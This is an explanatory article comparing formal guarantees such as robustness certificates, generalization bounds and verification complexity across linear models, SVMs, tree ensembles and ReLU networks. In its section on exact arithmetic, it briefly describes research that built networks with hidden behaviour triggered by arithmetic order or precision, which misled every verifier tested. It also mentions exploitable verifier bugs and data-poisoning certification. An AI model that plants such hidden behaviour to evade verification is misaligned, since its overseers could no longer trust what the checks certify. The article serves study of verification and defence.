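# Which formal guarantees from classical machine learning survive the move to deep networks

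## What is a formal guarantee, and what does it promise?

A formal guarantee in machine learning is a statement about a model that someone has proved from stated assumptions. As long as those assumptions hold, the guarantee covers cases that nobody has tested. For example, it might apply to every image within some distance of a given one, or to the average error on future images. Test results alone don't provide this. If a classifier labels 9,800 of 10,000 test images correctly, its accuracy on those images is 98%, but it may do better or worse on others.

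Researchers proved such guarantees for the models that dominated machine learning before deep learning, chiefly linear models, support vector machines and ensembles of decision trees. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of adjustable weights, have since displaced those models in vision, language and much else. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe that deep-learning systems largely lack formal guarantees in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the report on a yearly contest between programs that try to prove properties of networks. Whether each older guarantee carries over depends on what it is about and on which feature of the older model its proof used.

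### The models

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and predicts the class from the sign of the total, written sign(w·x + b). The inputs where the total is zero form a flat surface, the decision boundary. It divides the space in two, so Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, call the model a halfspace. If the weight vector w has length one, the absolute value of the total is the distance from x to the boundary. The margin is that distance, counted as negative when the predicted label is wrong.

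A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that separates the two classes in the training data with the largest possible margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Real data can seldom be separated cleanly, so the soft-margin version lets some training points fall short of the required margin and adds a penalty proportional to the shortfall. An SVM can also use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, to score a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to training points. The boundary is still flat in the larger feature space defined by the kernel, but it can curve in the original input space.

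In a decision tree, each internal node compares one feature with one threshold and sends the input left or right, until the input reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. The inputs that reach a given leaf therefore fill a box, with one interval per feature. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to verify trees. A tree ensemble adds up the leaf values from many trees and, with two classes, takes the sign of the sum. Random forests and boosted trees are both ensembles. A forest grows its trees independently on random resamples of the data, while boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

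Each hidden layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector, and then applies max(0, z), which replaces every negative number in the result with zero. The last layer skips the replacement and outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A hidden unit is on when it passes its value along and off when it outputs zero. Once the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the whole network reduces to a single linear function. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces joined at creases. With n hidden units, there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns.

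For a network, "margin" means the gap between the top two class scores, which is not a distance as it is for a linear model. Converting this gap into a distance requires a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input moves. A Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs, provides that limit.

### Robustness: the trained function near one input

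A robustness guarantee applies to a trained model and one input x. The model is locally robust at x for distance ε if it gives every input within ε of x the same label as x. This depends on how distance is measured. Much of the literature uses the largest change in any single feature, written ℓ∞. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, every pixel may shift by up to a tenth of the brightness range at the same time. Other work uses ordinary straight-line distance, written ℓ2.

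Chen and colleagues write r* for the smallest change to an input that flips its label. A certified radius is a distance within which someone has proved that the label does not change, so it is at most r*. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs in a test set that the model classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at a stated distance ε. Chen and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 78% at ε = 0.2 for a boosted model of 200 trees, trained for robustness on images of handwritten digits.

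Two kinds of program estimate r*, one from above and the other from below. An attack searches for a nearby input with a different label. If it finds one at distance 0.12, then r* is at most 0.12. If it finds none within 0.05, r* could still be smaller than 0.05, because the search may have missed such an input. For most models the search problem is non-convex, meaning that a search can get stuck at many points that are not the best solution, so practical attacks are not guaranteed to find the nearest input with a different label. If 90% of test images withstand an attack, then at most 90% are robust, and a better attack may lower that limit.

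A verifier analyzes the entire region around x at once. If it proves that no label change exists within 0.05, then r* is at least 0.05, whatever attacks anyone invents later. Since the attack gave 0.12, r* lies between 0.05 and 0.12, and narrowing that range takes a stronger attack or a tighter verifier. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, describe the attack's value as an overestimate of r* and the verifier's as an underestimate. They add that an attack strong enough to find a label change whenever one exists would amount to a complete verifier.

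A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every case. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a looser definition of completeness, under which the verifier need only return "true" whenever the property is true. An attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete under that definition, but it is not sound, so its "robust" reports prove nothing. For sound verifiers the two definitions coincide, since any answer other than "true" then implies that the property is false.

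Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a cautious estimate of the worst case, which may be too loose to certify a robust input. A result of "not verified" can therefore mean that the input is fragile or that the method is weak. Li and colleagues also separate deterministic verifiers from probabilistic ones, which may wrongly certify a fragile input with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.

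A robustness proof covers only disturbances within the stated set. A slight rotation of a picture can change individual pixels by far more than 0.1, in which case an ℓ∞ certificate with that radius does not apply. Robustness also does not imply correctness, since a model that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust.

A less obvious assumption is that arithmetic is exact. Proofs usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds downward, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that switches on only under a particular order or precision of arithmetic, and misled every verifier they tested. Although this was deliberate sabotage rather than ordinary rounding error, it shows that a sound proof about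 the mathematical network need not hold for the deployed one.

Verifiers can also have bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier certification code for one family of robust networks was unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. They wrote a replacement and proved the program itself correct. In the main track of the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools gave wrong answers or reported violations without a valid counterexample, in 55, 5 and 2 cases, though each solved well over a thousand cases. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, Kaulen and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, because a violation is easy to check by running the network on the offending input.

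### Generalization: error on new data

Generalization bounds concern average error on examples the model has not seen. A typical one has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of n training examples,

error on new data ≤ error on the training data + penalty.

The penalty shrinks as n grows and rises with a measure of the model's flexibility, which for SVMs involves the margin. The probability is over random draws of the training set, so with δ = 0.05, at most one training set in twenty would produce a model whose error exceeds the bound. Because the bound applies to average error, it doesn't guarantee the prediction on any particular new input. A robustness certificate does apply to a particular input, but it covers only that input and its neighbourhood.

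Bounds of this sort can be correct and still rule out nothing of interest. The language-model paper *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the standard example of a vacuous bound, an upper limit on classification error that exceeds 100%. By a stricter standard, a bound can reasonably be called vacuous when it is no better than random guessing. With ten equally common classes, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so a proved limit of 93% is already vacuous.

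The usual assumption is that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one fixed source. This assumption fails when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when a training set is full of near-duplicates. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, argue that nobody can verify it even in principle, because the source is a theoretical construct and we only observe samples. They prove bounds without any probability, in which the error on a new batch of data is at most the error on the old batch plus a term for how dissimilar the two batches are. Probabilistic assumptions can then be used to argue that the dissimilarity is small. The difficulty now lies in the dissimilarity term, which can't be computed without the new data, but the bound makes clear what the guarantee depends on.

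### Guarantees about the training procedure

Some guarantees concern the process that produced the model. The simplest is optimality, which means that training reached the best possible value of its stated objective. The SVM objective is convex, or bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and a solver can check that it has reached it. Optimality covers only the objective, so an optimal fit to mislabelled data is still a bad model.

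Stability means that a small change in the training data, such as replacing one example, changes the trained model or its error only slightly. Bousquet and Elisseeff developed this idea in 2002. Raginsky and Recht build on it and treat training as an optimization problem with data that can be changed slightly. In many probabilistic models of learning, stability is both necessary and sufficient for generalization to new data.

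A related guarantee covers deliberate tampering with data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) extends a technique for proving robustness to altered inputs to apply to altered training data. Privacy guarantees also limit how much a change in the training data can affect the result. Under differential privacy, the leading definition, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any training outcome by no more than a small fixed factor, so the model reveals little about whether that person was in the data.

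All of these guarantees depend on the procedure running as the proof describes. If a solver stops early, the optimality guarantee no longer holds, and if the objective is non-convex, there may be no way to confirm that a solution is optimal. A privacy guarantee can fail if the random-number generator is faulty, or if an engineer tunes settings on the private records without counting that use toward the privacy budget.

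### What "NP-complete" means

A guarantee may exist in principle but take too long to compute. The class P contains the problems that can be solved quickly, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, whether or not they can be found quickly. The question "is there an input within ε of x that gets a different label?" is in NP for ordinary classifiers, because one run of the model is enough to check any proposed input.

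NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a quick method for any one of them would give a quick method for every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes every clause of a logical formula true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". One benchmark in the 2025 verification competition converts a formula with v variables and c clauses into a ReLU network with one hidden layer of c + 2v units. The network can reach a certain output exactly when the formula has a solution, so a complete verifier that was quick on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Deciding robustness is NP-complete for both ReLU networks and tree ensembles, but for a single tree it takes only time proportional to the tree's size.

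NP-completeness describes the worst case, so particular instances may be easy. No one has proved that NP-complete problems lack a fast algorithm, either. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. A November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP, a related algebraic statement, does not settle the question, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

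NP-complete problems also do not necessarily take exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the long-standing conjecture that 3-SAT requires time 2 to the power cn for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm brings nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman. Even for 3-SAT it has had no practical effect so far, because the method amounts to exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

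### Four possible outcomes

A fair comparison measures deep networks against what the classical model really offered, which can be less than its reputation. Exact verification is NP-complete for a large forest too, and an SVM's error bound rests on the same uncheckable assumption about the source of the data as a network's. Against that baseline, a guarantee can fare in four ways:

- It survives unchanged. The same statement holds for an ordinary deep network, at the same strength and with no extra assumptions.
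- It survives weakened. A statement of the same type holds, but with a smaller certified radius, a looser limit on error, a probability in place of certainty, or a computing cost that confines it to small networks.
- It survives only for specially built or trained networks, because the proof needs a property that ordinary design and training do not supply, such as a small known Lipschitz constant.
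- It is lost. Either no proof is available, or the available proof yields only a vacuous number.

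## How is the robustness of linear models, SVMs and tree ensembles computed exactly?

Let r* be the size of the smallest change to an input that flips its predicted label. A single division gives r* for a linear classifier, and a scan over the leaves gives it for a single decision tree. Neither method extends to SVMs with curved boundaries, for which the main verifiers prove only lower bounds on r*, or to tree ensembles, for which exact verification is NP-complete.

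### Linear models

Suppose the total w·x + b is positive. Moving the input by δ changes the total by w·δ, and the label flips once the total drops below zero. So r* depends on how much a move of a given length can change the total.

Under ℓ∞, every feature can shift by up to ε at once. The worst move shifts each feature by the full ε in the direction that lowers the total, which takes off ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Under Euclidean distance, the worst move goes straight toward the boundary and takes off ε times the ordinary length of w. In both cases the loss is ε times a number that depends only on w and on the measure of distance. That number is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, and defined as the largest value of w·δ over all moves δ of length one. The total reaches zero when the loss equals its starting value, so

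r* = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

For a linear classifier with w = (3, −4) and b = 0, the point x = (1, −0.5) gives w·x + b = 3 + 2 = 5. The Euclidean length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the Euclidean distance to the boundary is 5/5 = 1, and the nearest boundary point is (0.4, 0.3). For ℓ∞ distance, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 5/7, about 0.71. Lowering the first feature by 5/7 and raising the second by the same amount reaches the boundary at (2/7, 3/14).

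The ℓ∞ distance is smaller because both features move by the full amount at once, and the gap widens as features are added. With d features, the sum of absolute weights can reach √d times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the factor can reach 28. The predicted class of an image at Euclidean distance 1 from the boundary may then change when every pixel shifts by 0.036.

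The formula makes a sound and complete verifier, since no change shorter than the distance it gives flips the label and some slightly longer change does. It also covers several classes if each class has its own linear score. The difference between the top score and any other class's score is linear too, so the formula gives a distance for each of the other classes, and r* is the smallest of these. The formula assumes that every point in the space is a legal input. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the nearest boundary point may not be a possible image, and the formula then gives only a lower bound on the true distance.

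A linear SVM fits this scheme once it is written in terms of w. Training often returns weights on training points instead, and the points with nonzero weight are the support vectors. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, recover w by adding up the weighted support vectors, and prove that their verifier is complete for a two-class model in this form if its arithmetic is exact. Without the conversion, each feature appears once per support vector, and interval arithmetic treats those appearances as if they could vary separately. For x between 0 and 1, for example, it gives x − x a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

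### Kernel SVMs

A kernel SVM also has a flat boundary, but in the kernel's feature space. The distance formula still applies there, and the kernel values between support vectors are enough to compute the length of the weight vector. This distance is exact in feature space, but users care about changes to the input. A ball around x in input space maps to a curved patch in feature space, and the nearest boundary point usually corresponds to no input.

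We can still compute a lower bound on r*. The popular radial basis function (RBF) kernel measures similarity as exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. In its feature space, the squared distance between two inputs is 2 − 2exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). If x lies at distance m from the boundary in feature space, any input with the other label must be at least m away from x in that space. Solving for the distance between the inputs themselves gives a certified radius of √(−ln(1 − m²/2)/γ), for m below √2. With m = 0.5 and γ = 1, the radius is about 0.37. The true r* may be much larger, because the nearest boundary point in feature space may not correspond to any input.

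Ranzato and Zanella's verifier instead computes a range that must contain the score of every input in the allowed region, and certifies the input if the whole range has one sign. Their example is a two-feature SVM with four support vectors and a degree-2 polynomial kernel. The input is (5, 1), and each coordinate may move by up to 1. Ordinary interval arithmetic puts the score between −9.23 and 12.74. That range includes zero, so interval arithmetic can't certify the input, even though the classifier is robust there.

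A more careful calculation writes the coordinates as 5 + e₁ and 1 + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ lie between −1 and 1, and keeps these symbols until the end. Contributions from different support vectors can then cancel, as they do in the real score. Squaring produces terms that don't fit this linear form, so the method combines them into one extra error symbol. The resulting score range, 0.20 to 3.07, proves robustness.

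The error symbol makes the method sound but incomplete, and having several classes makes it less precise still. In one of Ranzato and Zanella's examples, the winning class always scores at least 3.5 and its closest rival never scores above 3.2, so the input is robust. But the method computes a lower bound of 3.4 for the winner and an upper bound of 3.5 for the rival. Because these ranges overlap, the verifier cannot certify the input.

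On MNIST, the method certified a much larger share of test images for SVMs than DeepPoly, a neural network verifier, did for networks. DeepPoly's estimates may just be looser, so this doesn't establish that SVMs are more robust.

There has been little research on verifying SVMs. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) identified only one method, Ranzato and Zanella's. The method in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) certified a larger share of test images than theirs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. It treats verification as an optimization problem and uses Lagrangian duality, which replaces constraints with penalties, to obtain a lower bound on the optimal value, so it is incomplete too. An SVM's exact margin is an exact distance in input space only when the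 kernel is linear.

### A single decision tree

Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box of inputs, so r* is the distance to the nearest box with a different label. For each feature, the verifier computes the gap between the input's value and the box's interval, which is zero if the value lies inside. Under ℓ∞, the distance to the box is the largest gap. Suppose x = (0.5, 0.5) and a box with a different label contains the inputs whose first feature exceeds 0.6 and whose second is at most 0.2. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, so the box is 0.3 away.

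Storing a full box for each of n nodes, with d features, would take time proportional to n × d. Chen and colleagues reduce this to n by keeping only one running box and one running distance as their program walks through the tree. This works because each comparison changes only one interval. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that verification also takes linear time for other distances. In the example, the Euclidean distance to the leaf is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32.

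The proof works because a tree has a finite number of leaves, and an input can reach any of them with no other constraints to satisfy. It doesn't require smoothness or convexity.

### Tree ensembles

In an ensemble, an input lands in one leaf of every tree, and the leaves cannot be chosen separately. For example, if two trees both test a single feature x, and the input is x = 0.5 with a radius of 0.2, then x can move from 0.3 to 0.7.

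- Tree A outputs −2 when the feature is at most 0.6 and +1 above that.
- Tree B outputs +1.5 when the feature is at most 0.4 and −2 above that.

At 0.5 the sum is −4, so the prediction is negative. The sum is −0.5 from 0.3 to 0.4, −4 between 0.4 and 0.6, and −1 above 0.6. Every reachable sum is negative, so the prediction is robust. Adding the two trees' separate maxima gives 1 + 1.5 = +2.5, which wrongly suggests that the label can flip. No single value reaches both positive leaves, because Tree A's needs a value above 0.6 and Tree B's needs one of at most 0.4.

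With K trees of n leaves each, there are up to n^K combinations of leaves to check for conflicting comparisons. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that the problem is NP-complete. They also showed how to solve it exactly with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimizes a linear objective when some variables must be whole numbers. Their program has a yes-or-no variable for each comparison in the trees. Its constraints keep the answers consistent (a value below 3 is also below 4), select one leaf per tree, and require the sum of the leaf values to give a different label. A general-purpose solver then finds the smallest change to the input that satisfies the constraints, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

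Chen and colleagues recast the problem as a search in a graph, which shows more precisely where the difficulty lies. For a given radius ε, it works as follows:

1. Discard every leaf whose box lies entirely outside the region within ε of x.
2. Make each remaining leaf a node, and join two nodes if their boxes overlap. Two leaves of the same tree never overlap, so they are never joined.
3. Look for cliques, meaning sets of nodes that are all joined to one another, that contain one leaf from each tree.
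4. Add up the leaf values in each clique. The prediction is robust if no sum has the opposite sign.

In the two-tree example, the graph has four nodes and three joined pairs. The missing link is the one between the two positive leaves.

Step 3 relies on the lemma that if every two boxes in a set overlap, then all of them share a point. Without this property, a clique might contain leaves whose boxes overlap in pairs even though no single input can reach all of them. Three circles, for instance, can overlap in pairs without all three sharing a point.

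The proof starts with one feature, where each box is an interval. The interval whose left end is furthest to the right overlaps every other interval, so every right end lies beyond that left end, and the values just past it belong to all the intervals. The same argument applies to each feature, and combining one common value per feature gives a point that lies in every box. The ℓ∞ region around x is also a box, so including it among the boxes gives a common point within ε of x. The lemma works for any other box-shaped region too, so the same program can prove that one pixel may take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the prediction.

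Searching for all the cliques takes time min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)} for K trees of n leaves and d features, so it is feasible when there are only a few trees or a few features. With four trees of 64 leaves, n^K is about 17 million. With 200 trees of 256 leaves, n^K has 482 digits, and for images with hundreds of pixels the second term is also too large.

For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues therefore settle for a bound that can be tightened step by step. The crudest version adds up each tree's largest reachable value, which gave +2.5 in the example. To tighten it, the program divides the trees into small groups, finds the combinations of overlapping leaves within each group, and treats each combination as a single leaf. The lemma guarantees that the combination's region is also a box. The program then adds up the largest value from each group. This sum gives a tighter bound because it excludes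 combinations of leaves within a group that don't overlap. The program can then merge the groups into larger ones. The answer is exact once all the trees are in one group, and stopping earlier still gives a sound bound.

The table gives average ℓ∞ distances and times per input for four boosted models, with features scaled from 0 to 1. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and webspam is a collection of web pages.

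| Model | Attack (upper bound on r*) | Exact r* by MILP | Time for exact r* | Multi-level lower bound | Time for lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 200 trees, ordinary training | 0.070 | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5.1 s |
| MNIST, 200 trees, robust training | 0.367 | 0.264 | 615 s | 0.253 | 12.6 s |
| HIGGS, 300 trees, ordinary training | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |
| Webspam, 100 trees, ordinary training | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.4 s |

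For the robustly trained MNIST model, which has a certified accuracy of 78% at ε = 0.2, computing a lower bound on the distance took 12.6 seconds per image, while computing the exact distance with MILP took about ten minutes. The average bound is close to the average exact distance, but the exact average covers only 50 images because MILP was so slow, while the average bound covers 500. On webspam the bound is only about two-thirds of the exact distance. Letting the yes-or-no variables in the MILP take fractional values works badly. On the robust MNIST model this took 515 seconds per image and gave an average bound of 0.019, about a fourteenth of the exact value.

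The exact distances also reveal fragility that attacks miss. Both MNIST models classify 98% of unaltered test images correctly. The attack needed an average shift of 0.070 per pixel to change the ordinary model's prediction, but exact verification shows that 0.011 is enough.

Computing robustness exactly can be slow even for models that aren't deep networks. The HIGGS model has only 28 input features, yet MILP needed more than an hour for each input. Verifying ReLU networks exactly has the same worst-case complexity as verifying these ensembles, though running times in practice may differ.

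*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) measured how long exact MILP verification of tree ensembles took on six datasets, mostly tabular ones such as credit and fraud records. Verification time grew exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with both the depth and the number of trees. It ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds across datasets and training methods. Boosted trees were usually about ten times faster to verify than random forests.

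Gerlach and colleagues found no correlation between training time and verification time. The two most efficient ways of training robust forests produced models that took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. The extra work can be worthwhile, as the fraud data shows. An ordinary random forest's accuracy fell from 77% to 10% under input changes of about 0.00015, while a robustly trained forest with the same accuracy on unchanged inputs kept 76%.

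### Ensembles that are easier to verify

Exact verification is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, but restricting their shape can make it fast. The ensemble can be built from stumps, which are trees with a single comparison, or trained to be "large-spread", which means that thresholds on the same feature are far apart across different trees. How much either restriction helps depends on the distance measure.

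| Model | Exact verification, ℓ∞ | Exact verification, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | one formula | one formula |
| Single tree | linear time | linear time |
| Boosted stumps | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Large-spread ensemble, majority vote | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Large-spread ensemble, boosted | linear time | NP-hard |
| Unrestricted tree ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete |

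NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Each stump depends on one feature, so a sum of stumps splits into separate functions of each feature. Under ℓ∞, each feature can change by up to ε independently of the others. The verifier finds the worst value of each function within that range and adds them up. The sum is exact because a single input can attain all these worst values at once. Wang and colleagues showed that the computation is also easy when the perturbation is measured by the number of changed features. The verifier computes the most harm that changing each feature alone can cause, sorts the results, and adds up the largest ones, up to the number of changes allowed.

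Under Euclidean distance, the limit ε applies to the changes in all features combined. With ε = 0.5, moving one feature by 0.3 and another by 0.4 reaches the limit, since 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². An attacker has to choose which thresholds to cross, given how far each requires moving a feature and how much crossing it lowers the total. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, which is NP-complete. Wang and colleagues prove that verification is just as hard by turning any knapsack problem into a set of stumps. They also give a faster method that rounds the distance used to a grid, which is sound but incomplete. For a linear model, by contrast, changing the distance measure only changes the denominator in the formula for robustness.

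*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) introduced large-spread ensembles, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than 2ε apart. A feature that can move by at most ε can then cross thresholds in only one tree, so attacks on different trees use different features and never conflict. The earlier two-tree example violates this condition, because its thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 are 0.2 apart and a radius of 0.2 requires a gap of more than 0.4. That is why lowering x helps an attacker with one tree and hurts with the other.

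When a tree ensemble classifies by majority vote, the verifier starts by finding, for each tree, the smallest perturbation that makes that tree misclassify the input. It then sorts these perturbations by size and checks whether the smallest ones needed to fool a majority of the trees stay within the allowed size when combined. This takes O(N + m log m) time for m trees with N nodes in total.

Calzavara and colleagues tested a large-spread forest of 101 trees that tells the digits 2 and 6 apart, at ε = 0.015. Their verifier checked the whole test set in 129 seconds. An existing general verifier, run on an ordinary forest of the same size, left 166 images undecided even with ten minutes per image. Both forests were 99% accurate, and the large-spread forest had a certified accuracy of 94%. With one second per image, the general verifier could only place the ordinary forest's certified accuracy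 between 62% and 72%. Longer time limits narrowed that range to about four percentage points.

The restriction can reduce accuracy. On a malware dataset at the same radius, accuracy fell from 98% to 88%, though certified accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. The radii are also small, because a larger radius lets fewer trees use the same feature. If features run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.2, at most three trees can share a feature, since their thresholds must be more than 0.4 apart. Picking a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is NP-hard, so the training program uses rules of thumb to prune the forest and then shifts the remaining thresholds apart.

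Boosted trees add up numerical scores instead of voting, which brings back some of the difficulty. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) proved in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* that large-spread boosted ensembles can still be verified in linear time under ℓ∞. The verifier picks the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree and adds up their values. This sum of separate maxima was misleading in the two-tree example, but here the spacing of the thresholds makes it exact.

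For other distances the problem remains NP-hard. One attack may need only a small perturbation and barely change the score, while another needs a large one and changes it a lot, so the attacker again has to choose which attacks to combine within a shared budget. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target. Calzavara and colleagues offer an algorithm that works with distances expressed as whole numbers, and its running time depends on the size of the budget in those units. It is fast when coarse units are enough. With rounded distances it remains sound but may reject robust inputs.

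### Properties of the whole input space

Local robustness concerns one input at a time, and a failure isn't always a fault in the model. If applicants above a cut-off grade are accepted and those below it are rejected, two nearly identical applicants on either side of the cut-off must receive different answers. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Chen and colleagues' tool on 2,200 test inputs of a published classifier and found 258 robustness violations. In 35 of these cases, nearby training examples also had different labels, so a change in prediction was expected. In 137, the nearby examples all had the same label, and in 86 there were too few nearby examples to tell.

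Chandra and colleagues therefore look for a narrower fault called a "glitch", in which the output flips and then flips back as one feature rises slightly. An admissions model would have a glitch if it rejected grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepted 8.65. They found one in a breast-cancer model they had trained, and three oncologists independently confirmed it was an anomaly. Detecting glitches is NP-complete for tree ensembles, even when the trees are only four levels deep. Still, their MILP search handled most of the models they tried, including some with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8, within about an hour and a half.

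Sensitivity is also a property of the whole model. A model is sensitive to a feature, such as age or gender, if two inputs that differ only in that feature can receive substantially different outputs. Such a pair could lie anywhere, so a verifier must search the entire input space rather than the neighbourhood of one point. Earlier work showed that finding even one such pair is NP-hard.

Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, estimate how widespread the problem is. An ensemble's thresholds divide the input space into a finite number of boxes, and the output is constant within each box. Their program estimates the number of boxes where changing the chosen features can change the output enough. With the settings in their experiments, the estimate is within 10% of the true count with probability at least 90%. On ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, the program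 solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes each, while the best alternative solved 721. Each box counts once, whatever its size, so the result doesn't give the share of real people whose outcome could change.

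## Can neural networks be verified exactly too?

Exact verification is possible for any ReLU network, using the same mixed-integer programming that works for tree ensembles. Both problems are NP-complete. However, the regions on which a network is linear have more complicated shapes than the boxes of a tree, and a shortcut that helps with trees no longer works. The best verifiers compute quick bounds first and search exhaustively only where the bounds are too loose. They settle most of the questions researchers pose about small networks and some about large ones, but they don't scale to large language models.

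### The mixed-integer encoding

If every unit passed its value along unchanged, the whole network would be a single linear function, and each question about it would be a linear program, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out. Verification would then be easy, because a linear program, which optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints, can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from max(0, z), written relu(z) below.

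Suppose the value z entering a unit stays between l and u for every input in the region under study. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and its output a equals z. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and a equals 0. Both cases are linear. When l is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided, and the encoding gives it a variable s that must be 0 or 1, with four constraints:

- a ≥ 0
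- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·s
- a ≤ z − l(1 − s)

Setting s = 1 forces a = z and rules out negative z, while setting s = 0 forces a = 0 and rules out positive z, so the constraints reproduce the unit exactly. To test robustness under ℓ∞, the verifier adds the limits on each input feature and requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the input is robust. Any solution it finds is an input at which the predicted class ties or loses. Repeating the test while halving the range of possible ε gives r*, and ten repetitions narrow the range about a thousandfold.

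Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used this kind of encoding in 2019. Its running time depends on the number of undecided units, because k of them allow up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off. Tighter bounds l and u leave fewer units undecided, which can make even an exact method faster.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. The problem is hard because a few ReLU units can act as logic gates. Variables in a 3-SAT formula are either true or false, while a network's input can take any value from 0 to 1. But relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be at most zero forces x to be 0 or 1.

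One more unit per clause then checks whether that clause is true. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the unit relu(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these expressions zero.

Katz and colleagues' proof needed only one hidden layer but used more outputs than inputs. Weng and colleagues showed in 2018 that one output is enough if the network can have many layers. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proved that verification is just as hard when the network has only one hidden layer and one output.

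Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that approximating a network's maximum output within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so settling for an approximate answer doesn't avoid the problem. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (July 2026) reports that adding a little random noise to the weights doesn't avoid it either, which means the hard cases aren't limited to finely tuned weights.

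### Bounds and splitting

Interval arithmetic is the way to bound a network that requires the least computation. It computes a range for every unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to compute the next layer's, and continues to the output. For example, suppose a prediction holds as long as f(x) = 1.5 − relu(x) − relu(−x) is positive, where x is between −1 and 1. Each relu unit outputs between 0 and 1, so the computed minimum is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that f is always positive.

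That value would require both units to output 1 at once, which is impossible because one needs x = 1 and the other x = −1. Adding the separate maxima of two trees produces the same kind of error.

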